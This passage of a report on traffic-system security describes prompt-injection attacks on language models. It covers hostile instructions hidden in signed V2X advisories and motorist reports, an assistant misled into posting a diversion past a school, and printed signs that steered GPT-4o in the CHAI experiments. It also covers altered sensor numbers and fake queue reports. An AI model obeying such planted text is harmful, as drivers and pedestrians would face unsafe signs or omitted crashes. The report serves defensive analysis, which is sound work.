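| Connection to the network, without a password | 4 | The light changes from green to red without yellow |
| Permission to send detector data | 4 | One phase gets no green for 600 seconds |
| Control of local engineering settings | 1 | SCOPE's second controller crashes |
| None, because the fault occurs in ordinary operation or after a failure | 7 | Crossing movements have green together |
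| No route for an attacker established | 1 | SCOPE's second controller accepts a mismatch between the two controllers |

Two of the network findings concern SCOPE, which accepted unsafe timing settings from an unauthenticated sender. One setting removed the yellow light in all ten test runs. Another removed the pedestrian clearance time, which reduced the total time for pedestrians in the test from 10 seconds (5 of walk time and 5 of clearance) to 5.

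Open Controller could also skip the yellow, but for a different reason. If someone stopped the software during a green and restarted it, the software reset every light to red. This happened in all ten runs, but in none of the ten runs with a corrected version. The fault also affects authorised restarts, so a password would not have prevented it.

In the 600-second case, continuous detector demand on one movement kept its signal green while a conflicting phase waited. A truck stalled on a detector could produce similar demand by accident. After a correction, the waiting phase turned green at about 28 seconds.

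In openTLC, ordinary requests from vehicle detectors led to violations of both safety conditions. The software never applied the clearance times in its configuration, and a long test run produced 54 gaps that were too short. The conflict table also omitted three pairs of movements that cross, and the software gave both movements in each pair green at once. A controller that follows its table exactly can still cause a collision if the table is incomplete. A technician who copied the monitor's card from the same table would repeat the omissions in the monitor.

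SCOPE's second controller is the closest thing in the study to a conflict monitor, but it gave little protection because its connection to the main controller did not reliably force a safe state. When the two controllers started up, their light states differed in all 83 samples that Gao and Liu compared from one run, yet the main controller kept reporting a valid state. When Gao and Liu shut down the second controller, the main one stayed green and still reported that nothing was wrong.

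All these tests ran on ordinary computers, without the conflict monitor that a real cabinet contains. Going by the functions that Ghena and colleagues describe, a working monitor would probably have detected the conflicting greens and the missing yellow and put the intersection into flashing mode. It would probably not have reacted to the short pedestrian time or the 600-second wait. In the Helsinki trials, an unpublished component connected Open Controller to the physical signal controllers, which may have had their own protections. Three of the 17 findings come from tests of isolated components. The sample consists of three open-source projects, so it is no basis for estimating how common such faults are in the commercial controllers that most agencies buy.

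### A language model above the controller

Gao and Liu's findings are relevant to an agency that plans to connect a language model to one of these controllers, although they did not do so themselves. Much depends on how much authority the model has. If it can only request a phase, a sound controller delays the request until the minimum green and the clearance end, and rejects any combination that the conflict table forbids. In the Singapore simulation, the controller stayed within its minimum and maximum green times even when the language model set poor lane weights.

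A model that can edit the timing settings is more dangerous, because the controller then enforces whatever yellow or pedestrian time the model supplies, and its rule is no longer an independent check on the model. SCOPE enforced the unsafe values that researchers gave it. The corrected version rejects such values and substitutes normal ones, which restores a limit that the sender cannot remove.

Passwords would help less here than against an outsider, because an agency that lets a model operate a controller has to give it valid access, and an attacker who misleads the model through prompt injection can use that access. A maintenance assistant might plausibly restart a controller to clear an error. With the original version of Open Controller, that authorised command could remove a yellow light in front of moving traffic. If an attacker moved from the model's computer to the controller and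 replaced the controller's software, its rules would offer no protection, leaving only the monitor.

Even a protective layer without faults allows some kinds of harm. Neither safety condition limits how long anyone waits, so a signal that stayed green for Main Street all day would satisfy both. A maximum green time would end that green, but a model that chooses the phases could still alternate between Main Street's through traffic and its left turns and never serve Cross Street. If a hypothetical six vehicles a minute arrived on Cross Street, 60 would be waiting after ten minutes, possibly including an ambulance. The conflict monitor would not react, because it permits every combination of lights in that sequence.

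Delay is usually less dangerous than a collision, and staff would probably soon hear about a street that never gets a green light. Poor timing across a whole district is harder to detect. An attacker could cause it by changing when each intersection turns green relative to its neighbours, and Ghena and colleagues note that the result would resemble a badly managed road network. They cite a study by the city of Boston, which calculated that better timing at 60 intersections could save $1.2 million a year. A language model that coordinates many intersections could cause similar losses without breaking any signal rules, either through its own errors or because it received false vehicle reports.

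### Signs and motorway gates

A conflict monitor protects only its own intersection and cannot detect a false warning on a message sign. Other highway equipment needs separate protection, and work on this is under way in Georgia, for example.

On Interstate 75 north of Atlanta, remotely controlled gates allow the express lanes to reverse direction at different times of day. The motors of such gates are commonly operated by programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that turn sensor data into commands for machinery. Before the direction changes, a person or system has to confirm that the lanes are empty. This check is equivalent to the clearance condition at a traffic signal, and an error could put drivers in the path of oncoming traffic.

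In December 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech began a nine-month project with the Georgia Department of Transportation (GDOT) to protect these controls and the network around them. According to *Silicon Meets Asphalt* (Toon, 2026), they run a logic controller alongside a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network and its traffic, and study how the two interact. They are also evaluating machine learning that detects irregular data and could reveal an attack. Toon does not describe it as a language model, and it monitors the equipment rather than operating it.

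The researchers planned to finish this first phase with a report in September 2026. Toon's article, from August, describes what a road agency is trying but gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show how well the method works. An anomaly detector also does a different job from a conflict monitor. It can warn staff about suspicious data, but a person or another system must then put the gates into a safe state.

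According to AlbanyCEO's *Georgia DOT Wins National Award for Cybersecurity Initiative to Protect Traffic Systems* (2025), GDOT had already added protection closer to the road by installing secure edge devices in its traffic systems. The devices reduce the risk of attacks on signals and ramp meters, and GDOT used standard procedures to keep their configurations consistent. The department expects to need more such measures as it automates. Teague Buchanan, an IT administrator at GDOT, told Toon that automation would eventually help coordinate responses statewide instead of on one device or corridor, and that the department has to prevent attackers from taking over systems with that reach.

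## Hostile instructions inside genuine messages

If a traffic system passes incoming text to a language model, an attacker may be able to misuse the system without taking it over, by putting instructions in an ordinary message. The sender can be registered and the message can arrive unaltered, so it would pass the security checks that connected-vehicle networks already make.

### Four properties of a message

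Suppose a roadside unit sends out the advisory "Right lane closed ahead, use left lane", and an assistant in the traffic management centre reads it. Four properties of the message matter for security.

| Property | Question | What can establish it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Who sent the message? | A valid signature and certificate | Someone with a radio poses as the roadside unit |
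| Integrity | Did anyone alter it on the way? | The same signature | Someone changes "right" to "left" |
| Truth | Is the content correct? | Other evidence, such as a camera or a patrol | The road crew reopened the lane an hour ago |
| Instruction safety | Can the text direct the model that reads it? | Nothing in the message itself | Extra text makes the assistant omit another incident from its summary |

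A message can be accurate and still be unsafe. A correct report of a stalled truck may end with a sentence addressed to the assistant, and an operator who confirms the truck's position still doesn't know whether that sentence is safe. An outdated lane closure notice is inaccurate but contains nothing that would redirect a model.

Whether a message is safe also depends on the software that reads it. The same message can be harmless to a conventional program that reads only the lane number from a fixed field, but dangerous to a language model that reads the whole message.

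### What V2X certificates establish

In North America, vehicle-to-everything (V2X) devices get their certificates from the Security Credential Management System (SCMS). Each device has a secret key and a certificate from which other devices can obtain the matching public key. The sender uses the secret key to compute a signature from the message's exact contents, and the recipient checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. According to the US Department of Transportation factsheet *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*, a device ignores any message without a valid certificate.

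This secures integrity and authenticity. USDOT's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS)* describes authenticity as assurance that a message comes from a "trustworthy and legitimate source". The word "trustworthy" applies to the device, which must pass security tests before it can enrol. Passing those tests does not guarantee that each statement the device later sends is true.

A certificate also limits what its holder can do. According to a USDOT training course, the certificate lists the types of message or command its holder may issue. *System specific security*, from ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for intelligent transport, adds that permissions can include the region where the certificate is valid. For example, if a car's certificate covers only messages about its own movement, other devices will reject a roadside advisory signed with it. These permissions don't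 restrict the content of a message, so a roadside unit allowed to issue hazard warnings can issue a false one.

Medam (2026) points out in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* that certificates cannot establish whether a signed message is true, so a compromised car with valid credentials can keep sending plausible false data. Engineers call the search for such data misbehaviour detection. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from an association of car makers and telecoms companies, limits "misbehaviour" to incorrect content in V2X messages and misbehaviour reports. When a device exceeds a set threshold of misbehaviour, the SCMS puts it on a revocation list and other devices ignore it.

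There is no single method of detection. Slides from RIT (2026), a university in New York State, describe several:

- Software can flag physically impossible claims, such as a car that moves 300 miles in ten seconds.
- It can keep a reputation score for each vehicle and revoke the certificate when the score falls too low.
- Vehicles in an area can vote to exclude one of their number.

All of these have to allow for honest mistakes. *IPEK* (2026), which proposes a trust system for vehicle networks, assumes in its simulations that even honest vehicles sometimes misperceive an event, and do so more often the further away they are. Strict filtering also creates risk because, as Medam notes, discarding a real emergency-braking message to keep out a fake one is itself a safety failure.

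Misbehaviour detection partly checks whether messages are true, but it was not designed to detect hostile instructions in their text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026), a typical recent study, tests a detector on false positions, random speeds and delayed messages. Such a detector would not flag an advisory with the correct place and time, even if its text contained hostile instructions for a language model.

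The guarantee of authenticity also depends on how carefully organisations issue certificates. *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures* (Wille, Skytterholm and Meland, 2025), a study for Europe's national road directors, found few operational deployments and a shortage of specialists. The European system has three levels of service. The lowest, for tests and pilots, requires only a self-declaration and had more than 40 registered participants. The other two include a compliance check. An agency that feeds messages from a pilot into a language model should therefore check the level of the sender's certificate.

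In December 2026, Laskov's *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard* summarised a talk by the security researcher Q Misell on the European technology. According to the summary, the security architecture is "OK" but the problem lies in its implementation, and the organisations responsible for establishing trust are the weakest link. Wille and colleagues cite an older study with a similar finding. It examined certificate failures outside road transport between 2001 and 2020 and traced most of them to issuing authorities that misinterpreted the requirements, although experts had expected weak cryptography and software bugs.

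### Prompt injection, jailbreaking and false reports

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into an application, for instance in a chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in content that the application later processes for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person using the model.

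Researchers demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications built with GPT-4. In Microsoft's browser, the chat model could read the page a user had open, and it followed instructions there that the user could not see. Some of the systems tested retrieved outside text for the model, as road agencies' assistants now do, though none of them managed traffic.

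An attacker can plant hostile text in a document that a search later retrieves, or send it, for example in an email that an assistant will process. An attacker can also trick users into pasting the text into the model. An operator who copies a motorist's message into a chat window could do this without meaning harm.

Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, although people often confuse the two, as Willison (2024) complained. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, defines it as an attack on an application that joins its developer's trusted text to untrusted text. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to defeat the safety filters built into the model itself. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes both definitions.

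A motorist uses prompt injection when instructions in their report make an assistant leave a crash out of its summary. This differs from a jailbreak, in which an operator might coax the assistant into writing an obscene sign message. Safety training that resists jailbreaks may be little help against the motorist, because a short traffic summary contains nothing that a model would normally refuse to write.

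When a model's output leads to physical action, harmless wording is even less reliable as a sign that an instruction is safe. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots and points out that the safety of a command depends on the situation. "Move forward" is fine in an open space but catastrophic near a cliff. Similarly, "All lanes open" is a routine sign message, but it is dangerous if a truck is still stopped in one of the lanes.

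A false report can mislead an assistant without containing any instructions. If a motorist writes that a stalled truck has gone when it is still there, the assistant may repeat the claim while working as its developer intended, and a human clerk could make the same mistake. The remedy is better evidence about the truck, but that does not help against prompt injection, where the attacker's text changes what the assistant does with the information.

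Many road messages are commands, which makes it harder for a language model to separate instructions from data. "Use left lane" is meant for drivers, and an assistant should report it without acting on it. The model has to infer from the text who is addressing whom, and may rely on poor cues. When researchers quoted by Willison (2026) changed the style of hostile text but kept its meaning, the average attack success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent, which suggests that the models relied partly on style to identify the speaker. The researchers expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to recognise roles properly.

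### How text reaches the model

The basic V2X messages that vehicles broadcast consist of numbers, such as position and speed, and leave little room for hostile sentences. Text arrives by other routes. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) mentions text fields in hazard notifications, roadside advisories, maintenance notices, navigation updates, operator dashboards and phone apps. The table covers five routes relevant to a road agency. Agencies differ, so its entries describe plausible arrangements.

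| Route | Who may have written the text | What a V2X signature would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside advisories | Agency staff, contractors, or software that copies from another feed | The sending device and the finished message |
| Maintenance notes | Technicians and contractors | Nothing, although a login may identify the author |
| Public reports | Anyone with a phone | Nothing |
| Retrieved documents | Staff, consultants, suppliers, or members of the public who sent in comments | Nothing |
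| Operator chat | Staff, and anyone whose text they paste in | Nothing |

A vision-language model can also read text in a camera image.

Traffic-management software already receives reports from the public. Southwest Research Institute's brochure *ActiveITS traffic management* (2023) shows modules for the navigation app Waze, social media and emergency dispatch alongside modules for message signs and variable speed limits. The brochure does not mention a language model, but because the same product can contain both public input and the controls for signs, an agency that added a model could easily connect the two.

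Hostile text can have a lasting effect if the agency stores it. A motorist's report from March may resurface in July, when an engineer asks the assistant about earlier incidents at the same junction. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025), a study of models that predict vehicle movements, raises the further possibility that a traffic-management model might learn false causal relationships from fabricated reports and later recommend unsafe routes. The study does not test this, and it describes research on attacks against language models in transport as limited.

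Copying can also give hostile text a signature that its author could not have obtained. For example, an operator might paste a motorist's description containing hostile instructions into an advisory, which a roadside unit then signs and broadcasts. Another agency's assistant receives an authentic, unaltered message from a legitimate device, but the signature identifies only the device, not the motorist who wrote the words.

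### The credentialed insider

Dewangan and Msahli express the problem formally. Their attacker starts with an ordinary input *x* and adds hostile content *δ* to produce *x*′ = *x* + *δ*. The attack succeeds if

VERIFY(*x*′) = true and *f*(*x*′) ∈ *Y*ᵤₙₛₐfₑ

VERIFY checks the signature and certificate. The function *f* is everything that turns the input into an output, including the language model and any guardrails (software that screens a model's input or restricts its output). *Y*ᵤₙₛₐfₑ is the set of outputs that break the operator's policy. If *x* is the lane-closure advisory and *δ* is text that makes the assistant hide another incident, then *f*(*x*′) is a summary that omits that incident.

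Any change to a signed message makes the signature check fail, so the attacker has to add *δ* before the message is signed. The attacker can either get an honest sender to copy it, as the operator copied the motorist's description, or hold valid credentials. An attacker with valid credentials is a credentialed insider, who may be a dishonest employee or a stranger with a stolen account or control of a registered device.

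Insiders are the hardest attackers to stop with V2X security because their signatures are valid and they can stay within their permitted message types. Revocation works only after a problem has been detected, and a single hostile sentence among hundreds of accurate advisories gives a reputation system little evidence of one.

Permissions limit what some insiders can do. A person who controls one car can mostly send only false numbers about that car, but a contractor with an account for writing advisories can enter free text that other agencies' assistants may read. An agency that adds a language model should therefore review the accounts that can write text, including some that seemed unimportant when only people read it.

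The formal statement covers less than the practical problem. VERIFY refers only to V2X credentials, so the statement does not describe reports from a phone app or comments in a planning document, which no V2X device signs. The result also depends on how an agency defines *Y*ᵤₙₛₐfₑ. If its policy prohibits unauthorised commands but does not require messages to be true, a well-formed false warning would count as safe.

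Dewangan and Msahli assume that attackers cannot forge signatures, and they exclude jamming and physical tampering. They also limit their design to advisory uses outside direct vehicle control. Within those limits, they describe five kinds of attack:

1. The attacker gives hostile instructions in a single message.
2. The attacker spreads them over two messages, the first of which makes the second seem acceptable.
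3. The attacker gets the model to use tools without authorisation or to reveal sensitive information.
4. The attacker disguises the instructions with another language or altered characters.
5. The attacker buries them in a long document, where the model may lose track of its original instructions.

Dewangan and Msahli use "direct" and "indirect" differently from Greshake and colleagues. They use "indirect" for attacks that take two turns, and call an instruction inside a V2X message direct if it works at once. Greshake and colleagues would call the same message an indirect attack, regardless of the number of turns, because the victim's application processes it on someone else's behalf. A vendor's claim to stop "indirect injection" could therefore be based on tests that use either definition.

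### From a wrong answer to an action

If a model has tools, hostile text can make it take actions as well as give answers. David C compares this to an older security problem called the confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges induces a more privileged program to act for them. A motorist cannot post to a message sign, but an assistant with a sign tool can, and the sign's software would normally accept a command from the assistant's authorised account. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using them where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

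Dewangan and Msahli give a simple score for the risk from each kind of attack:

*R* = *p* × *I* × (1 − *D*)

The score is *p* × *I* × (1 − *D*), where *p* is the probability of the attack, *I* is its impact, and *D* is the share that the defences catch, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *D* is 0.5. If the worst outcome is a misleading answer with an impact of 0.1, the score is 0.01. If the same assistant can post to signs and the impact is 0.8, the score rises to 0.08, even though the model and the attacker are the same.

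These values are invented, and an agency would struggle to find real ones. Dewangan and Msahli suggest estimating *p* from the frequency of attacks in simulation logs, but that frequency depends on how many attacks the experimenters chose to run. The formula is more useful for comparing permissions than for predicting how often attacks will occur.

The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) has built the best-documented example of language-model agents with tools in traffic management. A smaller prototype in 2024 connected a model to a real crash-prediction program and to two dummy systems for work zones and travel times. SwRI reports that responses took 6.3 seconds on average and that the model used tools appropriately about 90.3 per cent of the time. Many of the misses occurred because no tool suited the request. The developers found no invented facts in any test, but they report no tests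 with hostile text.

The next project ran from October 2024 to October 2025 and connected several cooperating agents to a state transportation department's existing traffic management system. An operator types a request in ordinary language, and the agents, which use a commercial cloud model, choose from tools provided by a separate server. Each tool has a written description of its purpose and inputs. Some tools find information, such as the locations of past incidents, some retrieve help documents, and others perform actions in the traffic software. The institute's example of an action is displaying camera feeds.

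According to the Southwest Research Institute, the system can operate live, collecting data and performing real actions. The institute does not say that the system controls traffic signals or posts sign messages, and it reports no attack on the system. Displaying the wrong camera feed would normally do little harm, since an operator can switch back. The project is relevant to security mainly because the same kind of connection could carry more consequential commands if a developer added tools for them.

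David C passes on a simple rule for deciding which tools to allow, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should fall to that person's level. If *P* is the set of tools each party may use, an assistant that reads an operator's question together with a motorist's report would have

*P* = *P*ₒₚₑᵣₐₜₒᵣ ∩ *P*ₘₒₜₒᵣᵢₛₜ

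The operator may search records, draft messages and post them, but the motorist may not. The assistant keeps only the permissions that both of them have, so it loses every tool as soon as it reads the motorist's report. This is very safe but defeats much of the assistant's purpose, because an agency wants it to look up the location and check for related incidents. A developer could instead use a separate model without tools to reduce each report to a few fixed fields, such as place and incident type, and show the assistant only those fields. The motorist could still give false information but would have much less room to insert instructions.

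CISA and its partner agencies recommend a similar restriction at the network level. They prefer designs in which the control network sends selected data to the AI system, which has no permanent connection back in. An assistant that works on exported records can still give a wrong answer, but an attacker who misleads it has no direct path to the equipment.

### One report under three sets of permissions

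A hypothetical resident is tired of traffic on his street. When a truck breaks down nearby, he reports it through the agency's app. He describes the truck accurately but adds text meant to make the agency's assistant recommend a diversion along another road, which is narrow and passes a school. The assistant can search records and, depending on its permissions, draft or post sign messages. In this example, the attack works and the assistant adopts the resident's diversion.

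| Permission | What the resident's text leads to | What can still prevent the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only search | The assistant recommends the diversion in an answer to the operator | The operator has to accept the advice and write the sign message |
| Drafting with approval | A finished sign message waits for the operator, next to a genuine incident | The operator has to reject the draft |
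| Automatic posting | The sign shows the diversion within seconds | Fixed limits in the sign software; otherwise nothing until someone notices |

Read-only access leaves the most work to the operator, who has to think about where drivers will go when writing a sign message and may remember the school. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because the operator could still follow the advice. If the assistant also replies to members of the public, the resident might get it to include internal records in its reply, which requires no access to signs.

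The operator only has to approve a finished draft, which saves time in an emergency and is the reason for having the feature. But the draft also settles questions that the operator would otherwise have had to consider, such as which road to use and whether a diversion is necessary.

Automatic posting removes this last judgement. Drivers may already be on the narrow road before an operator can see the message and delete it. The agency could limit the damage by automatically posting only messages from an approved list. The list might include a warning of a stalled truck, but a person would have to approve any diversion.

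If the resident had only lied, for example by claiming that the truck blocked both lanes, an operator could catch the lie by checking the camera. In the injection case the footage matches his report, because the truck is really there. An operator who checks only the incident before approving the draft will therefore miss the problem. The operator has to check separately whether the incident justifies the diversion.

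### What approval catches and misses

An operator can reject a message that names the wrong road, refers to an incident that no camera or patrol can confirm, or reads strangely. Local knowledge also helps, since someone who knows that a road is narrow may reject a diversion onto it without suspecting an attack.

Operator approval works less well when the assistant also supplies the evidence. Greshake and colleagues found that a manipulated model could search for more material supporting the attacker's claim, misrepresent the results and show only some of its sources. The operator in the example might see a genuine page about diversion routes but not another page that rules out this road during school hours. Over-reliance on a normally accurate assistant would make that more likely, but a selection of genuine documents can mislead even a careful operator.

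Omissions are even harder to catch, because if hostile text makes the assistant leave a crash out of its summary, the operator has no draft to reject. An operator could judge every draft correctly and never learn of the crash. Ordinary software can help by comparing the summary with the list of open incidents and flagging any the summary leaves out.

An approval step covers only the actions that come after it. The assistant may have searched confidential records or sent a query to an outside service before the operator sees anything. Developers have to decide separately which of those earlier steps need permission.

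The approval screen can be misleading. Suppose the assistant writes a short description, such as "Warn drivers of stalled truck", and separately prepares the command for the sign. Prompt injection could make the two differ, so that the operator approves the description and the software carries out a command the operator has not seen. The screen should show the exact sign, text and duration, which conventional software can take directly from the command.

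Good records help an agency find out afterwards what happened. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system under its own identity, separate from those of human users and ordinary machines. Otherwise, the log might show only that the operator's account posted the diversion. David C also suggests recording the model's full input and output and watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. In the example, if several attempts to post a sign message were refused soon after reports arrived from the same phone, staff would have a reason to read those reports in full.

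## Misleading scenes and false sensor data

An attacker can also influence a model through its sensor data. If a camera captures words painted on the side of a truck, a vision-language model might read them as an instruction. The attacker could also supply a false measurement, such as a queue of 20 cars that does not exist, which the model would accept as fact.

A filter that searches typed messages for suspicious wording would miss both misleading text in a camera image and false sensor measurements. The words in the image never pass through the filter as characters, and a false measurement such as "Eastbound queue: 20 vehicles" is worded the same way as a correct one.

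An attack that avoids the filter does not always succeed. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) tested four models with 1,000 harmful requests, both as typed text and as pictures of text. GPT-4o complied with 36 per cent of the typed requests but at most 8 per cent of the pictures. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 47 and 22 per cent. The other two models, Mistral Large 3 and the small Qwen3-VL-4B, were almost as easy to attack with pictures as with typed text. The lower figures may not apply to roads, because the test used requests that developers train models to refuse, and a sign saying that a lane is open contains no harmful request.

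### The CHAI experiments

Most research on this kind of prompt injection uses digital images, according to *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of smart glasses. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) also printed their signs and put them in front of a robot. Their attacker cannot touch the target vehicle or its software and can only display a sign, but knows the developer's instructions to the model and can test signs on the same model beforehand. The researchers used a second language model to propose short phrases and an optimisation program to choose the wording and colours that worked across many images.

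The researchers used signs to attack GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The models had to choose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, identify a police car from the air, and choose a driving action based on a car's camera images. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on images that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

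| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

On the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer 51 per cent of the time when a sign was present, but it often gave that answer without any attack, so the sign accounts for only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without an attack but followed the signs more often, which the researchers attribute to its better ability to read them.

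The attack still succeeded in roughly 63 to 80 per cent of cases with artificial rain added to the landing and police-car images. The landing task was also run in a flight simulator, where the view changed as the drone moved. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to a debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs when there was one.

In the physical test, a second robot blocked the path of a small robot car, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers photographed the scene from the car in different positions and lighting. GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to go ahead in 4 per cent of cases without a sign, 88 per cent with a printed sign on the other robot, and 93 per cent with a sign beside the path. InternVL's error rate rose from 17 per cent without a sign to 54 per cent with the sign on the robot and 42 per cent with the sign beside the path.

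GPT-4o's explanation of one of these failures mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. Better obstacle detection would not have prevented this error, because the model had detected the obstacle and given the sign more weight.

An improvised sign would probably work less often than these figures suggest. Two of the researchers' simple signs failed to make the driving system move while pedestrians were crossing. On the landing task, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the original images with the full method, but only about 26 per cent of the time when the researchers did not optimise the sign's appearance.

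### From a robot to a roadside camera

Burbano and colleagues did not test a fixed roadside camera, but the same basic weakness should exist there, because a general model such as GPT-4o can read a sign in a roadside image just as it can in an image from a robot. Members of the public can also put text in view of the camera, on a vehicle or on private land beside the road. The success rates may be very different, though.

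Printed text misled vision-language models less often from farther away in tests by Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026). *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* tested six models with a camera-equipped ground vehicle and counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained the attacker's chosen word. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded in 81 to 99 per cent of cases at 1 metre, 50 to 89 per cent at 3 metres, and 5 to 36 per cent at 5 metres.

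A roadside camera is usually far from the traffic, but an attacker can compensate with larger letters. With the same lens, a panel 3 metres tall at 30 metres looks as large as a 30-centimetre sheet of paper at 3 metres. Such a panel can fit on the side of a truck. Smaller text would be legible with a higher-resolution camera or a narrower field of view, which would make the attack easier.

The viewing angle gives less protection than one might expect. Ling and colleagues describe their attack as robust to the angle, but their results fall from between 53 and 82 per cent at 45 degrees to between 3 and 31 per cent at 60 degrees. A camera 8 metres higher than a sign that faces it from 30 metres away looks down at about 15 degrees. The angle reaches 60 degrees only when the sign is within about 5 metres of the pole. A sign turned towards another street would be harder to read, but the attacker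 can choose which way it faces.

The task also differs, since CHAI's models selected an action, while a roadside model would more often describe the scene or answer a question about it. Such a model can still be vulnerable. In a simulated city, Ling and colleagues attacked ten models that were answering questions about the scene, with success rates from 20 to 98 per cent. Their attacker did not know the questions, so keeping an agency's prompts secret would not be a sufficient defence.

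A roadside computer may have room for only a small model. In an experiment with pictures of a tiger, *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that every model tested could read text in the image but only the larger ones followed it. This is weak evidence that small models are safe, because InternVL, with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL-4B, with about half as many, both often followed text in images.

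A fixed camera gives an attacker more time than a passing car does, because a sign can stay in view for hours instead of a few seconds. The agency also knows what a fixed camera's scene normally looks like, which gives it an advantage that the defender of a moving vehicle lacks.

### The cost of ignoring signs

Making the model ignore all text in images would be the simplest defence, but the model would then miss a "road closed" board or a sign held up by a worker directing traffic around the stalled truck. Burbano and colleagues reject this defence for vehicles, which sometimes need to follow such signs. They also consider authentication unsuitable for public streets, where nobody can list in advance everyone who may legitimately give directions.

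Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models on this conflict, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models both helpful signs, such as a warning that an appliance was out of use, and misleading ones. Many models could read the signs but seldom used them in their decisions. Models with better spatial perception followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones. Six existing defences also made the models ignore many useful warnings.

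The researchers' own defence separates the part of the system that describes the image from the part that decides what to do, and rates how reliable each sign is. It kept more than 95 per cent of the helpful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3 per cent. The results are promising, but the main tests covered image editing and household robot tasks. The defence would need separate testing on traffic cameras, with real roadworks signs, advertisements and lettering on vehicles.

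### One altered number

A language model can also receive sensor data as text, such as a list of nearby vehicles with their speeds and distances. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* describes an attack on such a model. The researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on highD, a set of vehicle movements that drones recorded above German motorways. The model predicts where a car will be over the next four seconds and whether it will change lanes.

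The attack changes one number about one neighbouring vehicle, such as its speed, by at most 10 per cent. A search program tries different changes, checks the model's answers and keeps those changes that increase the error. It needs no access to the model's internal workings. In tests on 1,000 traffic scenes, the root-mean-square position error after four seconds, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, rose by 29 per cent, from 0.70 to 0.90 metres. The F1 score for lane changes, which penalises both missed and falsely predicted manoeuvres, fell from 92 to 81 out of 100.

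Many of the new errors were false predictions of a lane change. The model recognised every car that was going to stay in its lane when there was no attack, but only 76 per cent of them under attack. A system that relied on these predictions might brake for a car that was staying in its lane.

Random changes of the same size had no clear effect, so a test with ordinary sensor noise would have missed the weakness. The researchers also tried three other versions of the model.

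| Version | Position error, normal | Position error, attacked | F1, normal | F1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, full training | 0.70 m | 0.90 m | 92 | 81 |
| Same model, training stopped early | 0.71 m | 0.75 m | 90 | 84 |
| Same model, with written reasoning | 0.69 m | 0.77 m | 95 | 88 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.88 m | 0.89 m | 87 | 80 |

The fully trained 13-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the smaller one in normal conditions, but the attack removed almost all of that advantage. Stopping its training early lowered F1 by 2 points in normal conditions and raised it by 3 under attack. The researchers suggest that long training makes the model depend too heavily on exact values. Having the model write out the notable features before its prediction improved accuracy in both conditions, perhaps because it then relied less on any single number. The extra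 writing takes computing time, which matters when the forecast covers only four seconds.

None of these changes removed the weakness, and all the results are preliminary. The search measured the error against the path each car actually took. An attacker on a live road would not know that path yet and would need a substitute. However, the researchers altered only one number at a time, and an attacker who controls several could do more damage. Allowing changes of up to 30 per cent to a single number lowered the F1 score to 72.

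These figures show that a language model can be sensitive to a small numerical error in an otherwise ordinary description of traffic. They do not measure the risk to a traffic management centre, because the model predicts movements for a vehicle.

### Invented queues at a Cologne intersection

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) describes an attack on a signal controller using false vehicle reports. The controller is a neural network, much smaller than a language model, that learned to control signals by reinforcement learning. It tried different actions in a simulation and received a reward for reducing queues and delay. Every ten seconds it chooses one of eight signal phases, using the reported queue and the waiting time of the first vehicle in each of eight lanes.

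The attacker sees only the traffic on one approach to the intersection and which signal phase is active, and has no access to the controller's software. The false reports can only add vehicles, and only to the two lanes of that approach. The attacker trains a rough copy of the controller on these observations and uses it to choose which false reports to send.

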